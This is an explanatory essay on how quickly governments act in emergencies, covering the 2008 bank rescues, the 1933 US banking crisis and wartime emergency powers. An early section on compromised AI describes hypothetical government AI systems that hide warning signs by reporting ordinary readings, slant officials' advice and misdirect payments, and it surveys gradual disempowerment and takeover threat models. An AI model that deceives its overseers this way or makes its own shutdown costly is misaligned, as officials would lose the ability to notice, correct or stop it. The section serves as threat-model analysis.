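# How fast governments act in acute crises, and whether they could when their own systems depend on compromised AI

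## Emergency action and the argument from past crises

Emergency action is binding action that a government takes faster than its ordinary procedures allow because it judges a threat to be too urgent for them. A legislature may pass in one day a law that would normally take months. A president may sign a decree, a minister may use an emergency power granted by an existing law, or a central bank may intervene in a market. Most democratic constitutions provide for emergencies in some form. According to International IDEA's *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a primer from an intergovernmental body that advises on constitution-making, these provisions let the authorities protect lives and property, keep essential services working and send relief where people need it most. For these purposes, they may also permit the government to limit some rights, concentrate decision-making in the central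 executive and even delay elections.

Governments put together bank rescues in the autumn of 2008 and lockdown laws in the spring of 2020 very quickly, and some people infer that they would move as fast against a crisis caused by artificial intelligence (AI). This inference is harder to assess when the government itself uses AI to draft laws, advise ministers, pay benefits and watch for danger, because the fault may then lie in the systems that officials would use to respond.

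### Forms of emergency action

Only a legislature can pass a statute. On Saturday 12 April 2025 the British government recalled Parliament from its Easter recess to save the steel plant at Scunthorpe. Both Houses approved the bill that day, the German broadcaster DW reported, and it became law on royal assent. The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* describes both the Saturday recall and the shortened timetable as highly abnormal. The last Saturday recall was in 1982, at the outbreak of the Falklands war. The UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* allows a minister to give a steel company directions about the use of its assets, but the minister still had to give them after the Act passed.

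A decree is a binding order from the executive, with or without later approval by the legislature. The constitution determines who may issue one. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) compared 351 constitutions, some defunct, and found that about 90 percent of countries now have constitutional emergency provisions. In 2017 the head of state could declare a state of emergency under 129 of 159 such constitutions (81 percent), and 56 percent required another body, most often a chamber of the legislature, to approve the declaration. Many let the head of state rule by decree during the emergency. Some countries allow decrees without any formal declaration. In Denmark, for example, the King may issue provisional laws in an emergency if parliament cannot assemble (Horváth, 2025, *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions*).

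Ukraine shows how quickly a government can act by decree. On the morning of Russia's invasion, 24 February 2022, the president signed a decree imposing martial law from 5:30 am, and 300 deputies approved it. The President of Ukraine's notice *President signed a decree on the imposition of martial law in Ukraine* (2022) is timed at 08:57. Parliament had a real part in this, since the decree entered into force that day together with the law approving it, according to a document published by the Council of Europe.

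Section 202(c) of the US Federal Power Act gives the energy secretary a standing power, which is a legal power granted in advance that an official can use without new legislation. During a winter storm in January 2026, the secretary used it to let the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, call on backup generators at data centers as a last resort; the order took effect immediately, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). The next day ERCOT (2026) asked for a second order to let power plants exceed their federal environmental permit limits, and received it within the day. Counts of constitutional clauses miss powers like these, which are granted by ordinary legislation. Even France's well-known state of emergency rests on an act of parliament rather than the constitution, as Horváth points out.

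Central banks can act on their own authority in the markets where they already operate. On 28 September 2022, as the price of British government bonds collapsed, the Bank of England announced that it would buy them and began the same day. It limited the purchases at first to bonds with more than 20 years left to run (Bank of England, *Gilt Market Operations*, 2022). In a letter a week later, the deputy governor, Cunliffe (2022), wrote that the purchases were meant to restore the market and protect credit for households and businesses.

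In all of these cases, someone already had the authority to act or could assemble the people who did. Officials also had a fairly clear picture of what was wrong.

### Measuring the response

"Within a day" covers only part of the time these responses took. The onset of a crisis is when a harmful process begins, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The trigger is the visible event after which officials and the public agree there is an emergency. The two nearly coincide in an invasion, but in some other crises they are years apart.

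Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, call the slow kind a creeping crisis, and their examples show that attention does not always rise with the danger. For years, organized crime grew in the Netherlands and experts warned about it, but politicians did not make it a priority. On 18 September 2019, an assassin killed Derk Wiersum, a lawyer for a witness against a gang leader, outside the lawyer's house in Amsterdam. The killing prompted politicians to call the next day for an integrated approach to the problem. Boin and colleagues add that a creeping crisis gives the authorities time to act, which is of little use if they do not realize they need to.

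This gives three intervals. Recognition time runs from the onset of the crisis until those with authority accept that they must act. Decision time runs from recognition to a binding law, decree or order. Delivery time runs from the binding decision until it takes effect in practice.

The division has an ancestor in economics. Milton Friedman (1948), in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, split the delay in any government response to an economic disturbance into the lag before officials recognize the need for action, the lag before they act, and the lag before the action has effects. A central bank can act very promptly, Friedman thought. A tax change takes longer, because officials must inform taxpayers, circulate new forms and give people time to adjust, and changes in public spending are slowest of all. Friedman suspected that the order is reversed once action has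 begun: spending puts people to work almost at once, while bond purchases work through most slowly. Friedman admitted that much of this was conjecture, but it is a useful warning against treating the fastest decision as the fastest remedy. (The boundaries differ a little. Friedman counted the circulation of tax forms as part of the delay before action, whereas delivery time includes everything that happens after a decision becomes binding.)

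With R for recognition time, D for decision time and L for delivery time, the whole response takes

T = R + D + L.

Suppose the harm grows until, at time W after onset, the government can no longer contain it. The government acts in time only if R + D + L < W. In a hypothetical case, recognition (R) takes 60 days, the decision (D) one day and delivery (L) 14 days. The response takes 75 days, and a parliament that worked twice as fast would save half a day. *Disempowerment spirals*, an essay on how complex systems fail, calls the end of W the critical threshold. This threshold typically comes well before the final collapse, while people still have a good deal of power but not enough to contain the harm.

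### Compromised AI and outages

An AI system is compromised when its outputs serve aims other than those of the officials relying on it. This can result from misalignment, where training has left the system with aims its developers did not intend, or from tampering, where someone has altered the system, its data or its instructions. In an outage, a system visibly stops working.

An outage alerts officials that they need a fallback, meaning a way of doing the same task without the failed or distrusted system, but a compromised system can hide that need. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that monitors hospital reports, wastewater and environmental sensors for early signs of an outbreak, and warns that such a system might become a single point of dependence. If the system stopped working, the health ministry would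 know within minutes and could telephone the hospitals instead. If it kept running and reported ordinary readings while a disease spread, the ministry would have no reason to call.

*Disempowerment spirals* distinguishes three capacities needed to respond to a threat: reasoning (noticing the problem and working out what to do), implementation (doing it) and, for groups, coordination. Infiltrators who tamper with an intelligence service's information attack its reasoning capacity, and the service may go on working hard at the wrong problem. Losing telecommunications would hurt all three capacities at once, so an outage can be worse than tampering in some respects.

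A government that discovers the compromise may still be unable to act on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that an organization may keep both the legal authority and the physical access to switch a system off, yet find the consequences of doing so unacceptable because no workable alternative exists. Independent fallbacks, staff who still know how to do the work, and rehearsed transition procedures can prevent this by making a shutdown less disruptive.

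### Gradual disempowerment and AI takeover

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that keeps them running. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI system plotting to seize power. It says that institutions have served people reasonably well because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, and that this need fades once machines do the work more cheaply. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies that gain from replacing people can spend the proceeds on shaping policy and opinion, so losses in one domain speed up losses in another. According to the paper, aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent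 this, and nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would. The researcher Tom Davidson is among those who have replied to the argument. A common objection is that people with faithful AI advisers would ask what was going wrong, hear the answer and act on it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios on different grounds and notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

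AI takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over society against human wishes. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses the term only for cases in which AI systems actively seize power. The term excludes cases in which a group of people seizes power with AI's help, or the world grows too complex for people to steer. The most far-reaching result Bales considers is disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

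That last reason assumes that people can act in time, but gradual dependence may make takeover easier even if it never disempowers anyone by itself. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a series of lesser disruptions that weaken a society's resilience until some critical event sets off a catastrophe. How much the society weakens depends largely on how quickly its government could stop relying on a suspect system. A hostile AI system would have little to exploit if withdrawal took three days or less, but if it took eight months, an attempt at takeover that would otherwise fail might succeed.

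### The argument and the rival view

The case for expecting a fast response rests on four premises.

1. Governments have acted within days in acute crises.
2. An AI crisis would also give a visible trigger.
3. The legal powers and procedures would be available.
4. The state's machinery would carry out the orders.

A government would therefore respond to an AI crisis within days, and its dependence on AI would not make takeover much easier.

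There is good support for this argument. Emergency action is common in both rich and poor countries. Bjørnskov and Voigt count at least 137 countries that declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014, and at least 125 national governments that did so over COVID-19. An AI system that cut off power or emptied bank accounts would cause damage that nobody could overlook, and Boin and colleagues accept that some events, such as an explosion or a large earthquake, leave little room for differing interpretations. Existing powers are often broadly worded, and a legislature can add a missing one in a day, as Britain's did for steel. Civil servants, police officers and engineers are people, and they can follow orders on paper. To act, the government has to notice the harm and be willing to accept the consequences of stopping it, but it doesn't have to understand the AI system.

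The rival view accepts that governments have acted fast but argues that the speed would not carry over, because it depended on conditions that compromised AI removes. The famous examples measure how long decisions took once a trigger had settled whether to act, and people remember them because they were fast. In each of them, the threat was also separate from the systems used to respond to it. A winter storm does not alter the grid operator's readings, and an invading army does not write the defending president's briefing. Compromised AI could withhold the evidence that would trigger a response, slant the advice on which officials declare an emergency, and misdirect the payments and instructions that follow. *Disempowerment spirals* compares this kind of threat to organized crime taking over a city, where the gang intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police, and each gain makes the next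 one harder to resist.

Legal powers also look less secure on this view. By Bjørnskov and Voigt's count, 48.6 percent of the emergency constitutions in force in 2017 named war or aggression as a ground for declaring an emergency, 37.6 percent named a national disaster, and only 25.7 percent named a general danger. Ordinary statutes cover many of the situations these constitutions leave out, but an official still has to decide that the facts meet the legal definition, and those facts may come from the suspect system. Concentrating power makes emergency action faster, but it is also a weakness here. If one person can declare an emergency, misleading that person may be enough to prevent a declaration or to obtain one against the wrong target.

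The fast-response argument needs all four premises to hold, while the rival view needs only one of the last three to fail badly. But a premise can fail partially. Without a public trigger, an auditor may still find the fault, but R grows from days to months. If the payment system is suspect, clerks may still send out checks, but L grows. The dispute is then about how much time each failure adds and whether the total is still less than W. That depends on how many of the state's channels for noticing, deciding and delivering run through the same AI systems, and on how many fallbacks its staff can still operate.

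## How long the 2008 bank rescues took

In the autumn of 2008 the US Congress took 13 days to turn a three-page Treasury draft into a law that gave the government $700 billion to rescue the financial system. The law came 18 days after the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers made the emergency obvious, and 421 days after credit markets first seized up.

### The thirteen months before Lehman

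The crisis has no single start date. American house prices peaked in 2005 or 2006, according to Posner and Vermeule's *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*. On 2 April 2007 New Century, a large lender to people with poor credit, filed for bankruptcy, and in June the investment bank Bear Stearns stopped investors from withdrawing money from one of its mortgage funds (Minneapolis Fed, *Post-Crisis Use of Financial Market Data in Bank Supervision*, 2012). People mostly missed these early signs (City A.M., *The global financial crisis 10 years on*).

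A common starting point is 9 August 2007. The New York Fed's *Financial Turmoil Timeline* records that the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds that day because it could not value the American mortgage assets in them. *The Financial Crisis* (Swagel, 2009) also dates the disruption from that August. Swagel was the US Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy until January 2009, and he admits that an insider's account will look defensive. Counting from New Century's bankruptcy instead would add 129 days to every figure below.

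McGraw Hill's *Time line of the financial crisis* lists a coordinated injection of cash by central banks on the same day as the August freeze. Many banks were also short of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and a loan from a central bank doesn't add to it. The Treasury was the natural source of new capital, but it had neither the money nor the legal authority to provide it.

Treasury officials saw trouble coming but misjudged its size. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, told staff in the summer of 2006 to prepare for a financial shock. In February 2008, an internal Treasury analysis projected unemployment of 5.5 to 6 percent by the end of the year, or 6.5 percent and above if the financial markets did worse than expected. Unemployment reached 7.2 percent in December. Swagel blames the models, which were linear and could not represent a collapse.

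Bear Stearns failed over the weekend of 14 March 2008, 218 days after the BNP Paribas freeze. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (Fed), financed its sale to J. P. Morgan and in effect took on the risk of losses on $29 billion of doubtful assets. Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis* quotes Paul Volcker, a former Fed chairman, as saying this went to "the very edge of its lawful and implied powers".

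The Treasury then planned for a wider crisis. Swagel and a colleague, Neel Kashkari, wrote a memo with four options: buy the banks' bad assets, insure them, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a government guarantee. They had a $500 billion fund in mind and wrote more than a dozen versions of the memo in March and April. All four options needed an act of Congress, and nobody at the Treasury thought Congress would pass one while the economy was still growing. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), who all worked on the rescue at the Treasury, recall in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* a fear that asking Congress and being refused might set off the collapse they wanted to prevent. (They date Paulson's request for options to February, before Bear Stearns failed.) According to Swagel, officials understood that Congress would act only once Paulson and the Fed chairman, Ben Bernanke, could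 say that the crisis was imminent, and that by then it might be too late.

Congress did pass one law that summer to rescue Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, private companies with implicit government backing that bought or guaranteed a large share of American mortgages. As their share prices fell, Paulson asked on Sunday 13 July for power to lend to them and invest in them. The housing act that granted it became law 17 days later, on 30 July. Paulson hoped that having the power would calm the markets enough that he would not need to use it.

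The official figures for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were misleading. Their regulator had said in July that both had adequate capital. On 28 July Paulson ordered a check of their books, and in August a Morgan Stanley team reported that both looked deeply insolvent. The regulator's own examiners took some time to accept this. The government took control of both companies on 7 September, 56 days after Paulson first asked Congress for rescue powers. The new law let the regulator do this without going back to Congress, so the delay in August came from finding out the companies' true condition and persuading people of it. Of the American rescues, this is the closest to a case of a government relying on information it could not trust. The remedy was several weeks of work by outsiders with access to the raw accounts.

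### From Lehman's failure to the first payments

Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy filing on Monday 15 September was easier to recognise as the trigger afterwards than on the day. Swagel remembers that Monday as feeling like a good day at the Treasury, because officials had let a failing firm fail. They had not foreseen that a money market fund would lose so much on Lehman's debt that its shares fell below their fixed price of one dollar. Savers treated such funds as being as safe as bank accounts. Investors in other funds rushed to get out, withdrawing $439 billion between 10 September and 1 October, according to the Yale New Bagehot Project's *Account Guarantee Programs*. Those funds had been lending to large companies for days or weeks at a time, and some of the companies told the Treasury that they might not be able to make payroll.

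The government's first two responses used old laws. At 9 pm on 16 September the Federal Reserve (2008) announced a loan of up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, a power that dates from 1932. On 18 September Paulson asked the president for permission to guarantee money market funds, and the president gave it the next day (Bush, 2008, *Memorandum on Use of the Department of the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund*). A fund that Congress set up in 1934 to deal in gold and foreign currency backed the guarantee with $50 billion (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Announces Guaranty Program for Money Market Funds*). Law & Liberty calls this use of the fund probably the most legally ridiculous action of 2008, because nobody had used it for anything similar, but accepts that it worked.

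Buying assets on a large scale required a new law. Paulson and Bernanke asked congressional leaders for one on the evening of 18 September, and the written bill followed on 20 September. (Accounts that date the proposal to 18 or 19 September may be counting from the meeting or the first reports of it.) The U.S. Treasury's *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008) would have let the secretary buy such assets from any financial institution headquartered in the United States, on whatever terms the secretary chose. It also ruled out court review. Members of Congress objected to both provisions, and much of the negotiation that followed was about executive pay and the government's share of any later profits.

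Negotiators reached agreement with the leaders of both parties late on 27 September. Two days later the House of Representatives rejected the bill 228 to 205, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 8.8 percent. The Senate passed a revised version on 1 October, with tax breaks added to win votes. The House approved it 263 to 171 on 3 October, and the president signed it the same day.

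The law created the Troubled Asset Relief Program, or TARP. On 14 October the Treasury announced that it would spend up to $250 billion of the program's money on shares in banks, and on 28 October it paid $115 billion to eight of the nine large banks that had agreed to take part, according to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2008), a report by Congress's auditors. Two weeks later, the Treasury secretary told reporters that the interval between announcement and payment was "a land-speed record" for Washington (Paulson, *Remarks by Secretary Henry M. Paulson, Jr. on Financial Rescue Package*). The auditors' date for the payments is more plausible than the one in his speech, 26 October, which was a Sunday.

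| Date | Event | Days from onset | Days from Lehman | Days from draft bill | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Aug 2007 | BNP Paribas freezes three funds | 0 | | | |
| 14 Mar 2008 | Bear Stearns rescue begins | 218 | | | Existing power |
| 30 Jul 2008 | Housing act | 356 | | | New law |
| 7 Sep 2008 | Control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 395 | | | July act |
| 15 Sep 2008 | Lehman fails | 403 | 0 | | |
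| 16 Sep 2008 | AIG loan | 404 | 1 | | Existing power |
| 19 Sep 2008 | Money market guarantee | 407 | 4 | | Existing power |
| 20 Sep 2008 | Treasury sends draft bill | 408 | 5 | 0 | |
| 29 Sep 2008 | House rejects the bill | 417 | 14 | 9 | |
| 3 Oct 2008 | TARP becomes law | 421 | 18 | 13 | New law |
| 14 Oct 2008 | Share purchases announced | 432 | 29 | 24 | October act |
| 28 Oct 2008 | First payments to banks | 446 | 43 | 38 | October act |

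The quickest responses came in the first four days after Lehman failed, and all relied on laws from the 1930s that officials interpreted broadly. New legislation took 17 days in July and 13 in the autumn, which is very fast for Congress, but both times the Treasury had waited to ask until it could point to a visible emergency.

### Why the Treasury bought shares instead of assets

Paulson had asked for the money to buy mortgage assets that banks could not sell, and defended that plan before Congress. The Treasury instead bought nonvoting preferred shares in the banks, which paid a fixed dividend.

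Time was a large part of the reason the Treasury bought shares in banks instead of their mortgage securities. Jester and colleagues explain that the banks held more than 20,000 different mortgage securities, each backed by its own pool of loans, so the Treasury couldn't set a single price for them all. It planned to find the prices by auction, but its advisers expected that even test auctions, for a few hundred million dollars, would have to wait until December, at least 59 days after the law passed. The Treasury could buy shares from every bank on the same standard terms.

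Buying shares also raised the banks' capital more than buying assets would have. Suppose a bank values a security at $60. If the Treasury buys it for $60, the bank has cash in place of the security and the same capital as before. If the Treasury pays $70, the bank's capital rises by $10. But if the Treasury spends the $70 on new shares in the bank, capital rises by $70. Jester and colleagues estimated that each dollar of new capital would support $8 to $12 of lending. With perhaps $2 trillion of distressed assets in the system, they doubted that even hundreds of billions of dollars in asset purchases would be enough. Swagel partly defends the original plan, arguing that the announcement alone would raise the price of mortgage assets, so the Treasury could pay a fair price and still leave banks better off than before.

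According to Swagel, Paulson did not initially ask Congress for the power to buy shares in banks because it would have refused. House Republicans would have seen it as nationalizing the banks, and Democrats would not have voted for such an unpopular bill without Republican support. Paulson disliked government ownership too. The final law still allowed share purchases, because it let the Treasury secretary, after consulting the Fed chairman, buy any financial instrument whose purchase was necessary for market stability.

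The insiders disagree about when Paulson changed his plan. Swagel says it was after the law passed, as markets kept falling. Jester and colleagues put it earlier, in the days after the House rejected the bill, when Paulson told President Bush that the government would probably have to put capital into banks. Paulson's November speech fits the earlier date better, since he said the need to act faster was clear by the time the bill was signed. If so, he already expected to need a different remedy from the one Congress was voting for. The law was worded broadly enough that the Treasury didn't have to go back to Congress, but Swagel concedes that poor explanation of the switch increased hostility to the whole rescue.

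Once the Treasury decided to buy the shares without private partners, officials and their lawyers drew up the terms in four days, from 9 to 13 October. They had no legal power to make a bank accept the money, so they made the terms attractive, with a dividend of 5 percent for the first five years and 9 percent after that. On 13 October the heads of the nine largest banks came to the Treasury, heard the terms and agreed.

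Other banks waited longer. Lawson and Kulam (2021), in *US Capital Purchase Program*, report that banks without publicly traded shares received their terms on 17 November 2008. Mutual banks, which have no shareholders, received theirs on 14 April 2009, 193 days after the law passed. The program paid $204.9 billion to 707 institutions and got back $226.8 billion. Lawson and Kulam credit it with steadying the banking system but find its effect on lending unclear.

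Payments to the general public had also taken longer than payments to a few large banks. The administration proposed a package of tax rebates in early January 2008 to support the economy, and Congress passed it in time for the president to sign it in mid-February. Most of the nearly $100 billion in checks and electronic payments went out between 28 April and 11 July, which Swagel thinks was remarkably fast work by the tax authorities.

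### Britain and Ireland

Britain's first rescue began a year before Lehman Brothers failed. On 14 September 2007 the Bank of England began supporting Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that could no longer borrow elsewhere, and depositors then queued to withdraw their money. The central bank acted promptly under its own powers, but the law allowing the government to nationalize Northern Rock did not pass until February 2008. Parliament took three days to pass it, one in the House of Commons and two in the House of Lords (20 and 21 February), according to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation*. The bill cleared the Lords 160 days after the Bank of England stepped in, and ministers had spent much of that time looking for a private buyer.

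The second British rescue was faster. The government unveiled a plan for its banks on 8 October 2008, 23 days after Lehman Brothers collapsed, according to a list of key dates compiled by Benefits Canada. Five days later it said it would put £37 billion of capital into three of the largest, Royal Bank of Scotland, HBOS and Lloyds TSB. The US Treasury had not yet announced its own share purchases, which GAO notes followed similar action abroad. Another country's example can help a government decide much faster, if the same remedy suits both countries.

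Ireland decided fastest. On the night of 29 to 30 September 2008, with its banks close to running out of cash, the government chose to guarantee the deposits and most other debts of six of them, and announced this before the markets opened. The guarantee covered about €440 billion, more than twice Ireland's annual economic output. Parliament had passed the necessary law by 2 October.

The decision stopped the immediate outflow of money, but ministers had made it believing that the banks were short of cash and otherwise sound. They were wrong, because the banks had lent enormous sums to property developers who could not repay them. The state eventually put about €64 billion into the banks, part of which it later recovered by selling shares, and in November 2010 it had to borrow from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund. The guarantee did not cause all of this, since the property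 loans would have gone bad anyway and Ireland might have rescued some of the banks without it. But it committed the government to the banks' creditors before anyone knew how large the losses were. US officials, by contrast, discovered the true state of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in August 2008, before the government took them over.

### Recognition, decision and delivery in 2008

The condition for acting in time, R + D + L < W, also shows where a government can save the most time. In an invented crisis, recognition takes 60 days, the decision 6 and delivery 14, for a total of 80. Halving the decision time saves 3 days, while halving the recognition time saves 30. If the harm becomes irreversible on day 70, faster lawmaking alone isn't enough, because even an instant decision would take effect on day 74. Recognizing the problem 11 days sooner would bring the total down to 69, just in time.

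Recognition took an even larger share of the time in the United States. It came on about 18 September 2008, when the leaders of Congress, which had the authority to provide the money, accepted the need to act. That was 406 days after the BNP Paribas freeze. The decision took another 15 days and delivery of the first capital another 25, for a total of 446. If Congress had decided twice as fast, it would have saved about a week, or less than 2 percent of the total.

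The Treasury had its options on paper by the end of April 2008, so recognition arguably ended then rather than in September. If it ended on 30 April, recognition took 265 days and the decision took 156, with the total unchanged. On this count, the government lost five months because officials had a plan but needed authority from Congress, which did not yet see the need to act. Better monitoring would not have shortened that part of the delay much. An earlier grant of authority might have, if Congress could have been persuaded to give it.

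Whether 446 days was soon enough depends on the harm in question. It seems to have been soon enough to prevent a general collapse of the banks, since the banking system survived, but this was partly because the government changed W along the way. The AIG loan and the money market guarantee slowed the panic long enough for Congress to reject a bill, reconsider and pass another, though they did not repair the banks' finances. If the Fed and the Treasury had not already had the powers to take those steps, 18 days from Lehman to a new law might well have been too long.

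The rescue came too late to prevent serious damage to the wider economy. Output fell by 4.3 percent between the end of 2007 and the middle of 2009, and unemployment peaked at 10 percent in October 2009, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *The COVID-19 Recession Is Unfolding Faster than the Great Recession*. Swagel suspects that how the government got the law passed made things worse. To win votes, Paulson and Bernanke told the country that its financial system was close to ruin, and families and companies then cut their spending all at once. Swagel doubts that smaller steps without the law would have avoided this, because other firms were already weakening and credit would probably have frozen anyway, perhaps sooner.

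## Standing powers, prepared drafts and shortened procedure

The Fed and the Treasury could act within four days of Lehman's failure because Congress had passed the necessary laws in the 1930s. Other governments that acted within hours held a standing power, had a text already drafted, or had a legislature that agreed to skip the usual waiting periods between stages of a bill. Some of the fastest cases combined all three.

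### Powers that need only a signature

Ukraine's president could impose martial law within hours of Russia's invasion on 24 February 2022 because a May 2015 law already set out the powers authorities would have, including to impose curfews, requisition property and restrict movement. Parliament approved the decree in less than a day, within the two days the constitution allowed. Officials also had experience of martial law from November 2018, when the previous president imposed it in ten regions for 30 days after Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait.

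But a standing power works only if someone is willing to use it. In early March 1933, American depositors were emptying their banks. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, a wartime law, arguably let the president stop the withdrawals by declaring a bank holiday, which would close every bank for a few days. President Herbert Hoover did not do so. Awalt, who supervised national banks at the time as acting Comptroller of the Currency, explains why in *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* (1969).

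At about 10 pm on 2 March the Federal Reserve Board met to discuss a letter from Hoover asking for its judgment and the text of a proclamation. Hoover's attorney general considered the legal authority "a mere shoe string" and advised using it only if everyone consented and Congress would meet to pass emergency legislation. Hoover therefore wanted Franklin Roosevelt, who would take over at noon on 4 March, to promise to call Congress. Roosevelt thought Hoover already had ample authority and would promise nothing before taking office. On 3 March alone the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lost more than $200 million in gold and $150 million in currency. Officials spent that night asking state governors to close their states' banks, and they sent a fire engine to wake the governor of Pennsylvania. Roosevelt proclaimed the national holiday on 6 March, without any change in the law since 2 March.

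Awalt also describes a smaller episode from June 1932, when a member of the Federal Reserve Board asked its lawyer for a memorandum on whether the government had the authority to stop people from exporting or hoarding gold. Eugene Meyer, who headed the Board, suggested answering orally instead. He thought President Hoover was so jittery that a memorandum showing the power existed might lead him to use it. Advisers can keep a standing power out of use by not drawing attention to it, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

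### Texts written in advance

Between the world wars, British officials kept a draft set of defense regulations and revised it constantly. Early in 1939 they divided it in two, because war might begin before there was time to pass an act. Code A held the measures that the country would need at once and that the government could introduce in peacetime. Code B held harsher ones, including detention without trial. Officials numbered the regulations in Code A consecutively so that no gaps would reveal the existence of Code B.

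Parliament returned early from its summer recess on 24 August 1939, the day after news of the German-Soviet pact. The Emergency Powers (Defence) Bill passed all its stages and received royal assent that day. It let the government make regulations for public safety, defense and essential supplies, and those regulations could amend or suspend any act of Parliament. Code A followed immediately. Code B came into force on 1 September, when Germany invaded Poland.

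The 1939 act did not allow the government to conscript workers. Parliament removed that limit with a second act on 22 May 1940, again passed in a single day, as German armies advanced through France. It let the government require people to put themselves, their services and their property at its disposal. The same day, the cabinet decided to detain large numbers of people on the far right. The government could make the necessary change to the detention regulation without going back to Parliament, and police arrested the fascist leader Oswald Mosley early the next morning.

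Ireland also had a draft ready. After Britain and Ireland signed a trade agreement in April 1938, Britain shared details of the emergency laws it was preparing, and Irish officials finished their own draft by 18 September, almost a year before the war. But the constitution protected emergency laws from legal challenge only during a war or armed rebellion, and Ireland meant to stay neutral. On 2 September 1939 parliament amended the constitution to cover wars in which Ireland took no part, and then declared an emergency. It passed the Emergency Powers Act in the early hours of 3 September. Parliament could amend the constitution this quickly because, in the constitution's first few years, an ordinary act was enough. Since 1941 an amendment has needed a referendum, so the same change would take weeks today.

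During the Cold War, British officials again kept emergency bills in draft. These would have given the police extra powers, allowed the state to take over property and transport, and set up regional governments in case the national one failed. Ministers did not put the bills to Parliament, partly because they thought them too fierce to be accepted in peacetime. The plan assumed that Parliament would be sitting when the crisis came and could pass the bills within hours or days. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 later gave ministers a standing power to make emergency regulations. Keeping a draft secret avoids a political fight, but it also prevents public criticism that might reveal the draft's faults, and the draft is useless if the legislature cannot meet.

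### The US banking act of 9 March 1933

Roosevelt signed the Emergency Banking Act about eight and a half hours after Congress convened. Treasury staff had prepared only part of the bill while Hoover was still president, though Greene, in *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*, writes as if they had prepared all of it.

According to Awalt, two of the bill's five titles came largely from drafts he had locked away earlier. Title II dealt with reorganizing failed banks. A small minority of creditors or shareholders could often block a reorganization, so the draft made a plan binding on everyone if the holders of 75 percent of a bank's deposits and other liabilities, or of two-thirds of its shares, agreed to it. Title III let banks raise money by issuing preferred shares, which Franklin Fort, a New Jersey banker and former congressman, had suggested to Hoover in March 1932. Awalt had the drafts written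 but found no opportunity to get them enacted.

Officials from the outgoing and incoming administrations prepared the rest in five days. Ogden Mills, Hoover's Treasury secretary, dictated an outline on the afternoon of 4 March. They had a definite plan by 2:30 am on 7 March, and government lawyers then turned it into a bill. Roosevelt kept correcting the text until noon on 9 March, which left no time to print copies for members, according to HeinOnline's *A New Deal on Banking Reform* (2023).

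The newly elected House of Representatives also met for the first time at noon that day. It still had to choose a Speaker, adopt rules and set up its banking committee. The Congressional Record (1933) shows that the majority leader, Joseph Byrns, asked for unanimous consent to take up the bill at once, with 40 minutes of debate and no amendments. Any one member could have blocked this, but nobody did. Bertrand Snell, the Republican leader, compared the country to a burning house and said members should let the president put out the fire in his own way. Robert Luce, another Republican, said that nobody could grasp the bill's full meaning by hearing it read aloud. Less than four hours earlier, Luce had introduced a separate bill on preferred shares in banks, not knowing that the government's bill would cover them.

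The House passed the bill at about 4 pm without a recorded vote. Ernest Lundeen, a member of the small Farmer-Labor Party, protested that 15 members had stood to demand a roll call. The US Constitution requires a fifth of those present, which would have been about 84 based on the clerk's noon count of 419. In the Senate, Peter Norbeck warned that trying to frame important banking law in an hour was likely to get senators into trouble, but he did not object, according to the Congressional Record. The bill's Senate sponsor pointed out that the proclamation closing the banks would expire at midnight. The Senate passed the House's text by 73 votes to 7, finishing by 7:30 pm, and Roosevelt signed it at 8:30, according to Financial History (2023). Some reference works give the votes as 435 to 0 and 96 to 0, which cannot be right, because the House did not count its votes and seven senators voted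 against the bill.

HeinOnline adds that no member of Congress read the bill. This is probably an exaggeration, because Roosevelt had discussed it with leading members the evening before and the Senate's banking committee had a few confidential copies. But most members voted for a text they had never seen, and some wanted to know who had written it. Louis McFadden, who led the Republican side in the debate, threatened to fight the bill if the interests responsible for the crisis were behind it.

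McFadden had some reason to ask. Awalt recalls that six leading bankers attended a conference on 5 March and that a partner in the bank J. P. Morgan joined several of the meetings where officials worked out the plan. This does not prove that bankers slanted the bill, and it soon became clear that officials did not want a Morgan partner around. But members had no way to check before they voted, so they trusted the president, who trusted the drafters.

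Officials also needed reliable facts about the banks. Early on 8 March, Awalt telegraphed the twelve chief national bank examiners and asked them to sort the banks in their districts into groups by 6 pm. The government had reasonably accurate information on the 5,938 national banks because examiners visited most of them twice a year. Awalt told senators that about 2,600 could reopen without the new law and about 5,300 with it. The government knew much less about state banks outside the Federal Reserve System and left the states to decide which of those should open.

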